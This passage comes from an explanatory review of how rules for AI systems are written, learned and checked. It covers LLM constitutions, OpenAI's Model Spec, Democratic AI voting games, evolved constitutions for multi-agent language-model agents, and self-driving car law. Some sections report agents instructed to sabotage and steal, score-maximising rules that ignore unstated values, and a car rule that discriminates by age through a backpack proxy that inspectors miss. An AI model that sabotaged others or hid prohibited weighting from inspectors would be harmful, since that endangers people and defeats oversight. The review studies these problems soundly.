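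Bell and colleagues then trained a small model, Mistral-7B, on each constitution. The two resulting models performed similarly on standard benchmarks, with both scoring about 62% on the general-knowledge test and nearly the same on the test of social stereotypes. The constitutions led to much larger differences in the models' answers to 100 prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers judged that 11% of the grounded model's answers contained harmful or violent suggestions, compared with 37% of the other model's.

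### What makes a good constitution

For these comparisons, Bell and colleagues drew up nine criteria, based on legal philosophy, political theory and guides to writing national constitutions:

| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Moral grounding | The principle has a sound ethical basis |
| Fairness | It treats everyone affected equally |
| Consensus | A diverse community could reasonably accept the constitution |
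| Generality | The principle applies across many contexts |
| Clarity | Its wording and intent are unambiguous |
| Coherence | The principles don't contradict one another |
| Feasibility | An AI system can act on the principle |
| Constancy | It will stay relevant over time |
| Faithfulness | It is hard to twist against its original purpose |

Fairness and consensus draw on the philosopher John Rawls, who held that a constitution must be acceptable to everyone under its authority. Generality, clarity and coherence draw on *The Morality of Law*, where the legal philosopher Lon Fuller set out what a system of rules needs to guide people. People cannot follow a rule they don't understand, or two rules that contradict each other, however good the aims.

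The grounded constitution doesn't fully meet Fuller's standard of coherence. Its first principle is to prefer natural expression to rigid structure, but its eighth is to give detailed, step-by-step instructions. If someone asks how to reset a router, a conversational reply would better fit the first principle, while a numbered list would better fit the eighth.

Fuller also required officials to apply the rules as announced. To check that, readers need to know both the text of a constitution and how the system turns its principles into a decision.

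### Three principles, two answers

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how much fever medicine to give a toddler. Answer A is blunt but gives the correct dose. Answer B is warm and natural but gets the dose wrong. Three principles from the grounded constitution apply. The percentages, which are invented, show how often each principle has predicted people's choices in the past:

| Principle | Past accuracy | Favours |
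|---|---|---|
| Avoid false or harmful information | 70% | A |
| Be friendly, kind and respectful | 60% | B |
| Prefer natural expression to rigid structure | 58% | B |

B wins two to one under majority vote, and the parent gets the wrong dose. A wins under a priority order that ranks the most accurate principle first. The three principles don't specify which procedure to use.

The past accuracies don't settle the choice in general either. If the principles make independent mistakes, the best way to predict what people would choose is to multiply the odds that each principle supporting an option is right, then compare the results. The odds for A are 70 to 30, or 2.33. The odds for B are 60 to 40 times 58 to 42, or 2.07, so A wins narrowly. If the principle supporting A had been right 65% of the time instead of 70%, the odds for A would be 1.86 and B would win. A formula that predicts people's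 choices could therefore recommend the wrong dose because of a small change in the data. A rulebook like those for self-driving cars avoids this by stating its priorities openly.

If Constitutional AI training picks one of these three principles at random for each comparison, B wins two-thirds of the time and the model learns to prefer it. A language model that reads the whole list would probably choose A, but it would be relying on its own ranking of a child's safety above tone.

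### How much the executor decides

In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) divide learning a constitution from preferences into three roles. A discoverer proposes principles, an annotator decides which answer each principle favours, and an executor combines the principles into a final verdict. They tested six language models on three collections of human choices, usually with 30 principles at a time. They ran the experiment with principles from the inverse method and again with refined ones.

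| | Original principles | Refined principles |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge matches people's choices | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote matches people's choices | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Priority order matches people's choices | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| Judge and majority vote agree with each other | 73.4% | 78.4% |

With the same original principles, the language-model judge and the majority vote disagreed in more than a quarter of comparisons. If their mistakes had been unrelated, they would have agreed about 53% of the time, so the principles do constrain the result but leave much of it undetermined. A judge that reproduces people's choices well may do so partly because of preferences it already had.

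The researchers refined the principles by discarding weak ones early and having a language model rewrite middling ones based on where they had succeeded and failed. An original principle might favour bullet points, while many refined ones include exceptions, such as a principle that favours concrete details unless the user wants a short answer. The annotator then has less to decide when detail and brevity conflict. This probably explains much of the increase in agreement.

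The two simple executors differ in how easily people can follow them. A priority order works as a short flowchart that checks each principle in turn until one applies. With 29 principles, the flowchart needs 59 endpoints. Clifford and colleagues prove that a flowchart for majority vote needs at least 16,384. Each endpoint must confirm at least 15 votes for the winner, leaving at most 14 free to vary, so one endpoint can cover at most $2^{14}$ of the $2^{28}$ ways that side can win. Counting votes is still easy to explain, but an algorithm that learns small flowcharts from data will tend to produce something closer to a priority order.

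Disagreement also arises before the executor acts. When all six models applied the same principles, two models that both considered a principle relevant agreed on which answer it favoured about 73% of the time, whether or not the principle had been refined. A single model repeating the task reached the same judgement 81% of the time.

Clifford and colleagues attribute a substantial part of the disagreement between models to different interpretations of the principles. But each model contradicted itself about 19% of the time, and changing models raised the disagreement by only about eight percentage points, which suggests that inconsistency within each model matters more. The weakest model also lowered the average agreement. With the original principles, pairs that included it agreed about 66% of the time, compared with about 75% for the other pairs. The study used older or smaller models,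 so the best current ones may agree more often.

Different models can also derive different constitutions from the same data. Given the PRISM choices, one model produced principles about relationships and understanding the user's concerns, while another's included advice on cash flow and regular maintenance. Each list let its model match about 66% of new choices. The data therefore don't support a developer publishing either list as the values of the people in the dataset.

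Clifford and colleagues suggest using these disagreements to improve a constitution. If swapping the executor or the annotator changes a verdict, the principles probably don't cover that case properly, and people can review it before training begins. This test would have flagged the case of the toddler's medicine for review.

### What developers do with public input

Public input has so far been only advisory for the companies that build language models. When Anthropic published its experiment, Claude still relied on a constitution that the company's employees had put together. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company compared its published rules, the Model Spec, with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries.

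OpenAI showed each participant between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and asked them to rank four possible answers to each and explain the ranking. It did not ask them to read the Spec. A language model ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

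The 80% figure is hard to interpret because of the executor problem. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had learned from data on human preferences, which probably affected how it read the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore reflect the model's earlier training. Having the same model rank the answers without the Spec would show how much the document contributed.

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In the automated version, a language model suggested new wording and kept it if it made the ranking model agree more with the participants. This resembles the inverse method but starts from an existing constitution. In the other version, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a language model checked them against participants' written reasons. For one conversation, the researcher noticed that people would want the model to recognise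 indirect signs of suicidal intent, and the automated version missed this. However, the second version would not work with millions of participants, because a researcher has to read the responses.

OpenAI adopted some changes, postponed others and rejected some on principle or because they weren't feasible. Its internal review considered risks that participants had not been asked to weigh, such as large-scale political manipulation. This was reasonable, since someone judging a single answer can't see what happens when a model gives it to millions of people. However, OpenAI did not show participants the final proposals, so they could not say whether it had understood them or respond to its reasons for rejecting changes.

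### Judgement or detailed rules

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI argues that as models take more consequential actions, they need to understand people's intentions and values well enough to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The new version drops much of the detailed guidance on style. It keeps firm safety boundaries and a chain of command for resolving conflicts between instructions, as Newsroom America reports in *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

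The argument has some force, because no list of rules can anticipate every request, and rigid rules can produce foolish results in unforeseen cases. *C3AI* also offers some evidence that broad principles can work, describing earlier research in which training on a few general principles about the good of humanity produced relatively harmless assistants. The same research found that specific principles gave developers finer control over behaviour, which supports using both kinds.

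Broad values leave more to the executor, though. "Care" doesn't determine how a model should answer a worried parent, so the answer depends heavily on how the developer trained the model. OpenAI has said its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec and that it is exploring new training methods, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026). Broad values also make public oversight harder. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* defends written constitutions partly because the public can read and debate them, but people can all approve of "care" while expecting different behaviour. Huang and colleagues raise a similar concern about their own principles and suggest also asking people to judge particular cases.

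Worked examples could make a model's judgement more predictable if they cover hard cases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar in substance to the old one and complains that many of its new examples have overdetermined answers. If every value supports the same answer, any sensible model will choose it, so the example doesn't show how to weigh values against each other. A more useful example might involve an adult who wants help to stop taking a prescribed medicine against a doctor's advice, where human agency and harm minimisation support different answers.

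## Rules found by trial: Democratic AI and evolved constitutions

Worked examples let people check a rule on paper. Researchers can also test a rule in practice and repeatedly revise it based on the results, but then they need a measure of success. A team at DeepMind used the votes of people who had played a game under the rules. Researchers working with language-model agents instead used a formula they had written in advance.

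### An investment game settled by vote

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) used reinforcement learning to find a popular way of sharing money. Four people play a game for ten rounds. In each round, one player receives 10 coins and the other three each receive the same amount, between 2 and 10 coins depending on the group. Each player keeps some coins and puts the rest into a common fund. The fund grows by 60%, and a sharing rule divides it among the players.

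The researchers took three rival rules from political philosophy. Suppose the richer player contributes 5 of 10 coins and the others contribute all 4 of theirs. The 17 coins grow to 27.2, and the rules divide them like this:

| Rule | Basis for sharing | Richer player gets | Each of the others gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equal shares | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Libertarian | Coins contributed | 8.0 | 6.4 |
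| Liberal egalitarian | Fraction of own coins contributed | 3.9 | 7.8 |

Under equal sharing, a player gets back only 0.4 coins for each coin contributed, so a player earns more by keeping everything and taking a share of what the others contribute. In the experiments, contributions fell from round to round. The libertarian rule removes this incentive but preserves the initial inequality.

The liberal egalitarian rule rewards people for giving what they can afford, but it can discourage the richer player from contributing. In the example, that player ends the round with 8.9 coins, including the 5 kept, and would have had 10 by contributing nothing. If the others had 6 coins each and contributed them all, the richer player would do better to contribute everything. This fits the researchers' observation that, under this rule, richer players contributed less when the others had less.

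Training an algorithm on live games would have been slow and expensive. The researchers therefore trained neural networks to imitate people, using roughly 4,000 records of earlier play. These simulated players chose how much to contribute, and a formula gave the probability that each would vote for rule A over rule B:

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1.4\,(p_A - p_B)}}$$

Here $p$ is the sum of the player's payouts from the fund over the game, each divided by the coins the player receives per round. Pilot tests had shown that this ratio predicted people's votes best. If two rules are otherwise equal, but one pays a player two extra coins over the whole game, the chance that the player votes for it rises from 50% to 80% if they get 2 coins a round, but only to 57% if they get 10. The poorer players also outnumber the richer one. An algorithm designed to win votes should therefore favour the poorer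 players, up to the point where the richer player stops contributing.

A neural network learned the sharing rule. It received each player's coins and contributions for the current round and set everyone's share of the fund. Over 10,000 updates, it adjusted its rule to win more simulated votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, which had been the strongest candidate in a simulated tournament.

### The rule that won

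Like the liberal egalitarian rule, the learned rule pays players according to the fraction of their coins they contribute, but it gives almost nothing to those who contribute less than about half.

New participants played ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under a rival rule, in random order, then voted for the one they wanted to play under again for money. Each rule's chance of being selected equalled its share of the group's votes, so nobody could gain by voting strategically.

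| Rival | Votes for the learned rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 513 of 776 (66%) |
| Libertarian | 450 of 740 (61%) |
| Liberal egalitarian | 951 of 1,744 (55%) |
| Rule trained on players who only maximise their earnings | 421 of 736 (57%) |
| Human referees | 62% of 244 |

The learned rule's narrow win over the liberal egalitarian rule depended on how equally coins were distributed at the start. The learned rule got 64.5% of the vote when everyone received 10 coins and 54.5% under moderate inequality. Under the greatest inequality it got 47.4%, which is not reliably different from half.

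The rule trained on earnings-maximising players shows why it mattered to imitate real people. It paid mostly the three poorer players, who together formed a majority, but the richer player soon stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off. When all players started with equal coins, the two learned rules were about equally popular.

The human referees were 61 former players who practised for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote they won. They rewarded poorer players too little for contributing generously. But they had far less practice than the algorithm, so their performance is weak evidence that people couldn't have found an equally popular rule.

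Koster and colleagues gave the network no memory of earlier rounds, partly so that people could describe its rule in words. They reject "AI government" and see the method as a way to develop policies for elected representatives to consider. They acknowledge that the method could favour a majority at a minority's expense, as averaging could in the Moral Machine system.

### Learning without a rival

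The 2022 method needed a good rival rule to train against. *HCMD-zero* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) removed that requirement. The researchers started with a random sharing rule and had people play two games under it, then vote for the game they preferred. Since the rule was the same both times, the votes reflected differences in how the players behaved. A model learned from these votes what kind of game people liked, and the algorithm adjusted the rule to produce more games of that kind. New people then played under the revised rule.

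After seven cycles with 1,656 participants, the new rule won 54.3% of votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. It closely resembled the earlier learned rule, although the researchers had used only about a quarter as many games. This similarity between the results of two training methods is better evidence for the rule than the narrow vote, though both methods used the same game. The method also requires people to be governed by unfinished rules during training, which does little harm when only a few coins are at stake but would be hard to justify for food deliveries or traffic.

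People can also vote on the sharing rule without an algorithm. In *Participation Costs Narrow Democratic Cooperation* (Salahshour, Shabani and colleagues, 2026), 76 groups of five played a similar game for 25 rounds. In some groups, members voted each round on whether the fund should go to people who had contributed at least the average, to people who had contributed no more than the average, or to everyone equally. Members of groups with free voting contributed an average of 6.99 out of 10, compared with 3.88 in groups that always shared equally. Most voters in the free-voting groups chose to reward contributors, which fits the penalty the algorithms had learned.

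People voted less when voting cost money. At a price of 3 units per vote, they abstained 40% of the time and contributions averaged 5.12. Abstainers could still benefit from a good rule while others paid to maintain it. Similarly, if an operator kept asking busy people for their views, some might stop answering, and the rule would increasingly reflect those who still had time.

### When the goal is money instead of votes

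Some of the same researchers later replaced votes with a fixed goal. *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that was trained to maximise the total that players took home. It allocated resources from a common pool of 200 units, and players chose how much to return. Whatever they returned grew by 40%, but the pool could never exceed 200 units, and the game ended early if it ran out.

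Equal allocations usually led to collapse because people could take their share and return nothing. Allocations proportional to each player's last repayment kept 60% of games going for all 40 rounds, but never with all four players still active. Under that rule, anyone who returned nothing received nothing in the next round, so they could never recover. The learned policy cut such players off for only a few rounds, then made them a generous offer to bring them back. Players earned about 150% more under the learned policy than under proportional allocation, the most productive of the simple rules, and their earnings were more equal.

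The researchers then wrote a simpler rule that imitated the algorithm. It shares a fraction $w$ of the pool equally and allocates the rest in proportion to the last repayments, with

$$w = \left(\frac{R}{200}\right)^{22},$$

where $R$ is the number of units in the pool. When the pool is full, everyone gets the same. At 180 units, only about 10% of the pool is shared equally.

In a final comparison, a retrained version of the algorithm earned players more than the simple rule did, but it also produced more inequality. Players clearly preferred the simple rule, rating it as fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation. The algorithm's objective did not include these qualities, so its training did not favor giving up earnings for them.

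The instructions may partly explain the preference. Players under the simple rule read how it worked, while those under the algorithm were told only that it aimed to maximise everyone's earnings. Still, one benefit of a simple rule is that it can be explained. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) likewise recommends judging such systems by whether people can understand and inspect their principles, as well as by overall performance.

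### Six agents on a grid

*Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Kumar, Saito and colleagues, 2026) describes Constitutional Evolution, a search for a constitution that would help six language-model agents live together in a simulated world. The search involved no voting and learned only from a score, whereas the constitutions described earlier drew on human input.

The world is a six-by-six grid. Two teams of three agents gather wood, stone and gems for two building projects over 40 turns. Each agent can see only the squares next to it and can take one action per turn, such as moving, gathering, depositing, sending a message, attacking or stealing. Every ten turns, an "Overseer" removes the agent that has deposited the least, so at most two of the six can survive. Harming a rival can therefore be as useful to an agent as working harder.

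The researchers score each run with the formula

$$S = \max(0,\ 0.5P + 0.3V - 0.2C).$$

$P$ is the average progress on the two projects, $V$ is the fraction of agents alive at the end, and $C$ measures attacks and thefts.

The search began with a constitution that told agents to sabotage opponents and hoard resources. A language model rewrote the rules based on the constitution's score, productivity and conflict rate. The researchers tested each new version in two simulated runs and kept promising ones for further revision. They maintained three populations of constitutions, which exchanged their best members every five rounds. This helped the search avoid getting stuck. One run with a single population did get stuck, with agents spending most of their time sending messages.

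The best score passed 0.25 in round 11 and reached 0.577 in round 23 of 30, when the rule "Deposit First" appeared. This rule requires an agent carrying anything its team needs to deposit it immediately. Six lower-priority rules cover matters such as where to gather, when to share and when to send a message. The last forbids attacks and theft except in response to an attack, on the grounds that "Minimizing conflict protects score."

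### Where the gain came from

Kumar and colleagues compared the evolved constitution with one that told agents to be helpful, harmless and honest, and one written by Claude 4.5 Opus. The table shows how many points each part of the formula contributed:

| Constitution | Productivity | Survival | Conflict | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful, harmless, honest | 0.149 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.249 |
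| Written by a model | 0.254 | 0.100 | −0.018 | 0.332 |
| Evolved | 0.456 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.556 |

The parts for the model-written constitution add up to 0.336, a small discrepancy in the paper. Survival is the same in every row because two agents, the most the Overseer allows, survived under each constitution. Productivity therefore accounts for the entire gain over the helpful, harmless and honest constitution, and about nine-tenths of the gain over the model-written one.

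The researchers also tried 27 sets of weights, and the evolved constitution always beat the helpful, harmless and honest one. But the two constitutions had the same survival and conflict results, so the more productive one must win with any positive weight on productivity. The test therefore couldn't show whether the result depends on how much a designer values each goal.

The gain in productivity came largely from agents talking less. Under the helpful, harmless and honest constitution, 62.2% of actions were social, mostly messages, compared with 0.9% under the evolved one. An agent told to be honest might announce that it had found wood instead of depositing it. This is good evidence that specific instructions can work better than vague ones in a narrow task. But the game made each message use up an agent's whole turn, which left fewer turns for other work.

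The comparison with the model-written constitution is less informative. Kumar and colleagues say that Claude knew the objective, but the prompt they print describes the game without giving the scoring formula. Claude also had only one attempt, while the search had 30 rounds of feedback. The result supports repeated testing, but a model might write equally good rules if it knew the formula and could revise its work.

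Two of the ten runs behind the evolved constitution's average came from the search that had selected it, which could inflate the result. The effect is probably small, since if those two runs averaged the search's score of 0.577, the other eight averaged about 0.551. A greater limitation is that every test used the same tiny world, so the results don't show whether the rules would work elsewhere.

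The reported productivity also seems too high for the game's published rules. With the Overseer removing an agent every ten turns, the six agents have at most 180 turns between them. Under the rules in the paper's appendix, an agent can gather one unit per turn, but finishing 91% of both projects takes about 270 units. The software presumably let agents gather faster than the paper describes.

### Evolved rules against rules the agents wrote

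*Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) compared evolved constitutions with ones the agents made themselves. Every ten turns, each agent could propose up to two amendments, which the agents adopted by majority vote. The researchers call this deliberation, although they turned off the debate stage.

The researchers used three settings: a grid, a game in which agents contribute tokens to a common fund, and a market where agents trade goods. In further tests of the fund game, they changed how much the fund grew but kept the evolved rules the same.

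| Setting | No constitution | Agents' own rules | Evolved rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.257 | 0.319 | 0.458 |
| Trading | 0.429 | 0.419 | 0.438 |
| Fund multiplied by 1.5 | 0.336 | 0.376 | 0.472 |
| Fund multiplied by 1 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| Fund multiplied by 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

The evolved rules did best on the grid and in the original fund game. The differences in trading were too small to be reliable. When the fund shrank contributions by a quarter, the evolved rules came last because they still required every agent to contribute all 10 tokens. Agents writing their own rules knew the new multiplier and could adapt.

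The productivity score understates the damage because it compares agents' average wealth with what they would have if everyone contributed everything, and that amount fell too. Full contribution gives each agent 15 tokens a round at a multiplier of 1.5, but 7.5 at 0.75. The agents' income under the evolved rules therefore halved, even though their score rose slightly.

Niranjani and colleagues attribute much of the evolved rules' advantage in the original fund game to punishment. An agent could spend one token to take three from another, and the evolved rules required agents to do this to anyone who had contributed less than 10. None of the 30 groups that wrote their own rules proposed this, but only ten of them were playing the fund game, the one setting with an action designed for punishment. Agents in 29 of the 30 runs adopted penalties such as automatic deductions, but the simulator could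 not enforce them.

The evolved rules may have raised scores partly by reducing punishment. With a multiplier of exactly 1, the fund only redistributes tokens, so contributing can't change the agents' average wealth. Yet agents following the evolved rules scored higher than agents with no constitution. Under the published rules, only punishment destroys wealth. The agents with no constitution probably either punished one another often, though the paper records no conflict in any of these runs, or lost tokens through missed moves. The evolved rules limited each agent to one punishment token per round and left little reason to use it.

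### What a score leaves out

Kumar and colleagues justify the stability score with moral theory. Productivity represents the utilitarian goal of a larger total, survival Rawls's concern for the worst-off, and the conflict penalty the harm principle. But survival only measures how many agents remain, and the Overseer always removes the agent that has contributed least, which does little to protect the worst-off.

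The weights also determine how much of one goal can make up for a loss in another. With six agents, each death lowers the score by 0.05, as much as a drop of ten percentage points in productivity. A constitution that let one more agent die but raised productivity by 15 percentage points would score higher. Each attack or theft lowers the score by 0.02, but only the first ten count, so further violence has no effect on the score unless it kills someone. These are moral choices that a designer might defend, but an algorithm that maximises the score will follow them even if no one has noticed them.

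A score can also omit its designers' own criteria for success. Kumar and colleagues say that a society succeeds only if it completes both projects and each team has a survivor, but the scoring formula includes neither condition. Productivity in the ten runs with the evolved constitution stayed so close to 91% that none can have completed both projects, so all ten failed by this definition.

Runs on the grid in *Internal vs. External* lasted 80 turns, and the Overseer removed one of the six agents every ten turns, so none survived in any condition. The evolved rules still had a "stability score" of 0.458 because the agents had built most of their projects before being removed.

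Changing the definition of conflict changes which behaviour the score penalises. In *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game*, Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2026) used nearly the same formula for two rival factions, but counted aggression only within a faction because they considered attacks on the other side a "legitimate strategic tool". When each faction tried to maximise its own score on a grid, both mostly built things. To make them compete, the researchers had to reward each faction for the gap between its score and its opponent's.

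Economic simulations raise the same problem. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews the AI Economist, a system that learned tax rates by maximising productivity multiplied by equality, so a 10% gain in productivity makes up for a loss of about 9% in equality. The system recommended marginal tax rates above 50% at every income level, rising to 80% for people on lower incomes, which few voters would be likely to accept.

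Researchers still make value judgements when they let people vote on rules. In Democratic AI, they chose the game, recruited the voters and gave each vote equal weight. During training, the algorithm also maximised a formula that predicted simulated votes. But the researchers had based that formula on real votes, and new participants could reject the resulting rule. Constitutional Evolution gave nobody the chance to reject its rules. That chance matters because people may prefer a rule that scores lower on the researchers' chosen goal, as players did in the 2025 experiment.

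A fixed score is much cheaper to use. Balaguer and colleagues spent about $40,000 on their study, mostly because people had to play the games, whereas one search for a constitution cost $50 to $100 in language model fees. Designers could combine the methods by using a score to find several candidate rules, then showing people what happened under each and asking them to choose. People shown the 80-turn grid, for example, would see that no agents were left.

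## What the law requires of learned driving rules, and how compliance is checked

Letting people reject learned rules they dislike doesn't ensure that the remaining rules are legal. The law is more specific for self-driving cars than for most other autonomous systems, so self-driving cars offer the best test of whether anyone can check a learned rule against the law.

### Germany's ban on weighing lives

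In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed a group of lawyers, philosophers, engineers and car-industry executives, chaired by a former constitutional judge. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) published 20 rules, several of which apply directly to learned preferences:

- A car must put human life before animals and property.
- In an unavoidable accident, it must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age, gender or physical or mental constitution.
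- Nobody may offset victims against one another, although general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".
- People who create the risk must not sacrifice people who had no part in it.
- Manufacturers may not deploy a car that keeps learning on the road unless it meets safety requirements and respects the other rules.

The commission also doubted that anyone could program a choice between two lives in an ethically unquestionable way. Under German law, a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully but is not necessarily culpable. Courts reach such verdicts after the event, in light of its special circumstances, and the commission thought these verdicts could not readily be turned into general instructions in advance. This is a serious objection to learning emergency rules from verdicts, as GenEth does.

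The 20 rules were advice, but Parliament made some of them binding in the Act on Autonomous Driving, in force since 28 July 2021. The Act allows driverless vehicles in defined operating areas if a person, the "technical supervisor", can intervene, according to Luther's *Special Newsletter Autonomous Driving*. It also added section 1e to the Road Traffic Act, which requires an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If the car can't avoid harming something, the system must put human life first. If it can't avoid endangering one person or another, it must not weight their lives by personal characteristics.

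Section 1e doesn't mention the number of people at risk, so it leaves open whether a car may swerve away from five people towards one. It also omits the commission's protection for people who had no part in creating the risk. *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (Kirchmair, 2023) refers to the Act's "(non-)regulation" of moral dilemmas. The Act is still in force. Parliament last amended its approvals ordinance, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), in May 2026.

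### Britain's careful and competent driver

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle passes the "self-driving test" if it can travel autonomously, safely and legally. The Act also requires the government to write safety principles that aim for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for safer roads overall.

The government's consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026), proposes ten principles. Under these, cars should obey traffic law and the Highway Code, respond to hazards early, behave predictably and avoid adding disproportionate risk for any group of road users. The tenth principle, which affects learned rules most, is that data from human drivers should come from comparable places and circumstances and sufficiently represent unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding British drivers.

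A speed rule learned from recordings in which most drivers speed would fail that test. A manufacturer could remove the unlawful drives from the data, but it would first have to decide which drives were lawful.

The government left explainability out of the principles because it thinks other parts of the regulations can handle it better. A neural network could therefore satisfy all ten principles even if nobody can read its rule.

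The consultation closed on 9 September 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026). ITS UK, an industry association, supported the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). The ten principles bind nobody until the government adopts a final version. The full framework is expected in late 2027, according to Beyond the Vote (2026), which summarises parliamentary correspondence.

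### Approval under UN and EU rules

In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers will have to run an audited safety management system, use credible tests, show that the car poses no unreasonable risk, and monitor the car after sale. The car must drive at least as well as a competent human.

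One part of the package, a technical regulation for countries including the United States, relies on a "safety case", a structured argument backed by evidence. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, notes that the draft set no quantitative performance requirements. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its own regulations.

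The other part, draft UN Regulation No. 185, was not yet in force in early December 2026. The treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, and the regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do. UN News had expected the rules to take effect in about a month, but CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that a UN official expects the regulation to take effect in January 2027.

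In the European Union, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 requires a fully automated car to obey the traffic rules of the country where it drives. Like German law, it bans weighting lives by personal characteristics. It also bars the car from putting its occupants' lives above those of people outside. Manufacturers can register up to 1,500 vehicles of each type a year under a small-series scheme. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifted that limit in March, but only for cars that park themselves.

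The EU's AI Act of 2024 affects cars mostly indirectly. It treats AI safety components in many products as high-risk, but exempts those in vehicles from most of its direct duties because vehicles have their own approval law. When the Commission writes new vehicle rules, it must take into account the Act's high-risk requirements, such as those on training data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. The recitals to the March amendment don't mention the Act, whose general start date was 2 August 2026, so its main effect on driving rules is probably still to come.

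### A learned preference for the young

A manufacturer that used the Moral Machine voting system's learned weights in Germany would have to remove the preference for sparing the young. Deleting only the weights for children could reverse that preference, because the system also has a weight for the total number of victims, and adults would keep their extra weights. For example, if each death counts −1, with an extra −0.5 for a girl and −0.1 for a man, the car would hit the man rather than the girl. Without the girl's extra weight, her death would count −1 and his −1.1, so the car would hit the girl. It would still be weighing lives by personal characteristics. To comply, the manufacturer would have to give every human character the same weight.

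Removing age before the algorithm learns can fail in a way that is harder to see, because the algorithm can use another feature as a proxy for age. Suppose the training data has equal numbers of children and adults, and people value sparing a child by two points more than sparing an adult. Nobody cares about backpacks, but 90% of the children carry one and 10% of the adults do. People with backpacks therefore average 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 points, and everyone else averages 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. Without an age feature, the algorithm gives a backpack a weight of 1.6, the difference between the two averages.

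Now the car must choose between a random child and a random adult from the same population:

| Who carries a backpack | How often | Whom the car spares |
|---|---|---|
| Only the child | 81% | The child |
| Both or neither | 18% | Either, at random |
| Only the adult | 1% | The adult |

The car spares the child 90% of the time even though its formula doesn't include age, so an inspector who read the list of features would find nothing obviously illegal.

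A swap test can expose the problem. The tester builds pairs of simulated scenes in which a child and an adult trade places, taking their belongings with them, and everything else stays the same. A rule that ignores age should spare the child in about half of the scenes. In 1,000 independent scenes, chance would rarely push the result outside 47% to 53%, so a result of 90% is a clear failure. If the tester changes only the age label and leaves the backpack where it was, a car that responds to the backpack makes the same choice both times and passes.

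The repair is to leave age in while the algorithm learns and set its weight to zero afterwards. The algorithm then assigns the preference for children to age and gives the backpack a weight of zero. This works here because the example is simple. In real data, where dozens of features overlap, other weights may still carry some of the preference, so the tester should repeat the swap test after the repair. The repair also requires the manufacturer to record people's ages.

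Removing age from all of a car's decisions would be a mistake. Under the EU rules, a car's strategy for avoiding or reducing harm should take account of road users' vulnerability, and Britain's draft principles call for particular consideration around children, older adults and disabled people. A car can use age, or a proxy for it, without trading one life for another, for example by slowing down early near a school.

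In an emergency, accounting for vulnerability can conflict with the ban. If a collision would kill 10% of 30-year-olds and 30% of 80-year-olds, a car that minimises expected deaths would hit the younger person. The manufacturer could say the car was weighing physical risk, while the younger person's family could say it was weighing age. The EU rules contain both requirements but no guidance on reconciling them. A cautious manufacturer could have its cars account for vulnerability when preventing emergencies but ignore it when choosing between two people.

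### Turning a traffic rule into a formula

To check a car automatically, engineers first have to translate the law into something a computer can measure. For the German rule on following distance, an engineer can work out the gap needed for a sudden stop from both cars' stopping distances:

$$d_{\text{safe}} = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_f}.$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $t$ its reaction time and $a$ its braking rate, while $v_f$ and $a_f$ are the speed and braking rate of the car in front. The rule then becomes a formula in temporal logic:

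$$\mathbf{G}\big(\text{following} \rightarrow \text{gap} \ge d_{\text{safe}}\big),$$

which means that whenever the car is following another, the gap must be at least the safe distance.

At 50 km/h, the safe gap is about 18 metres if the car reacts in one second and brakes at 6 m/s² while the car in front brakes at 8 m/s². If the car reacts in half a second, the gap falls to 11 metres. The American three-second recommendation would give about 42 metres. The German rule contains none of these numbers, so how the car applies the law depends partly on the engineer's assumptions.

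The formula also needs exceptions. If another driver cuts in, the gap shrinks through no fault of the car, so an engineer might allow the car three seconds to drop back. To check the formula, lawyers can judge a set of recorded drives, and the engineer can compare their judgments with the formula's results. Agreement is evidence that the formula is right for similar cases, but it doesn't prove that the formula captures the law.

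### Looking for contradictions and gaps

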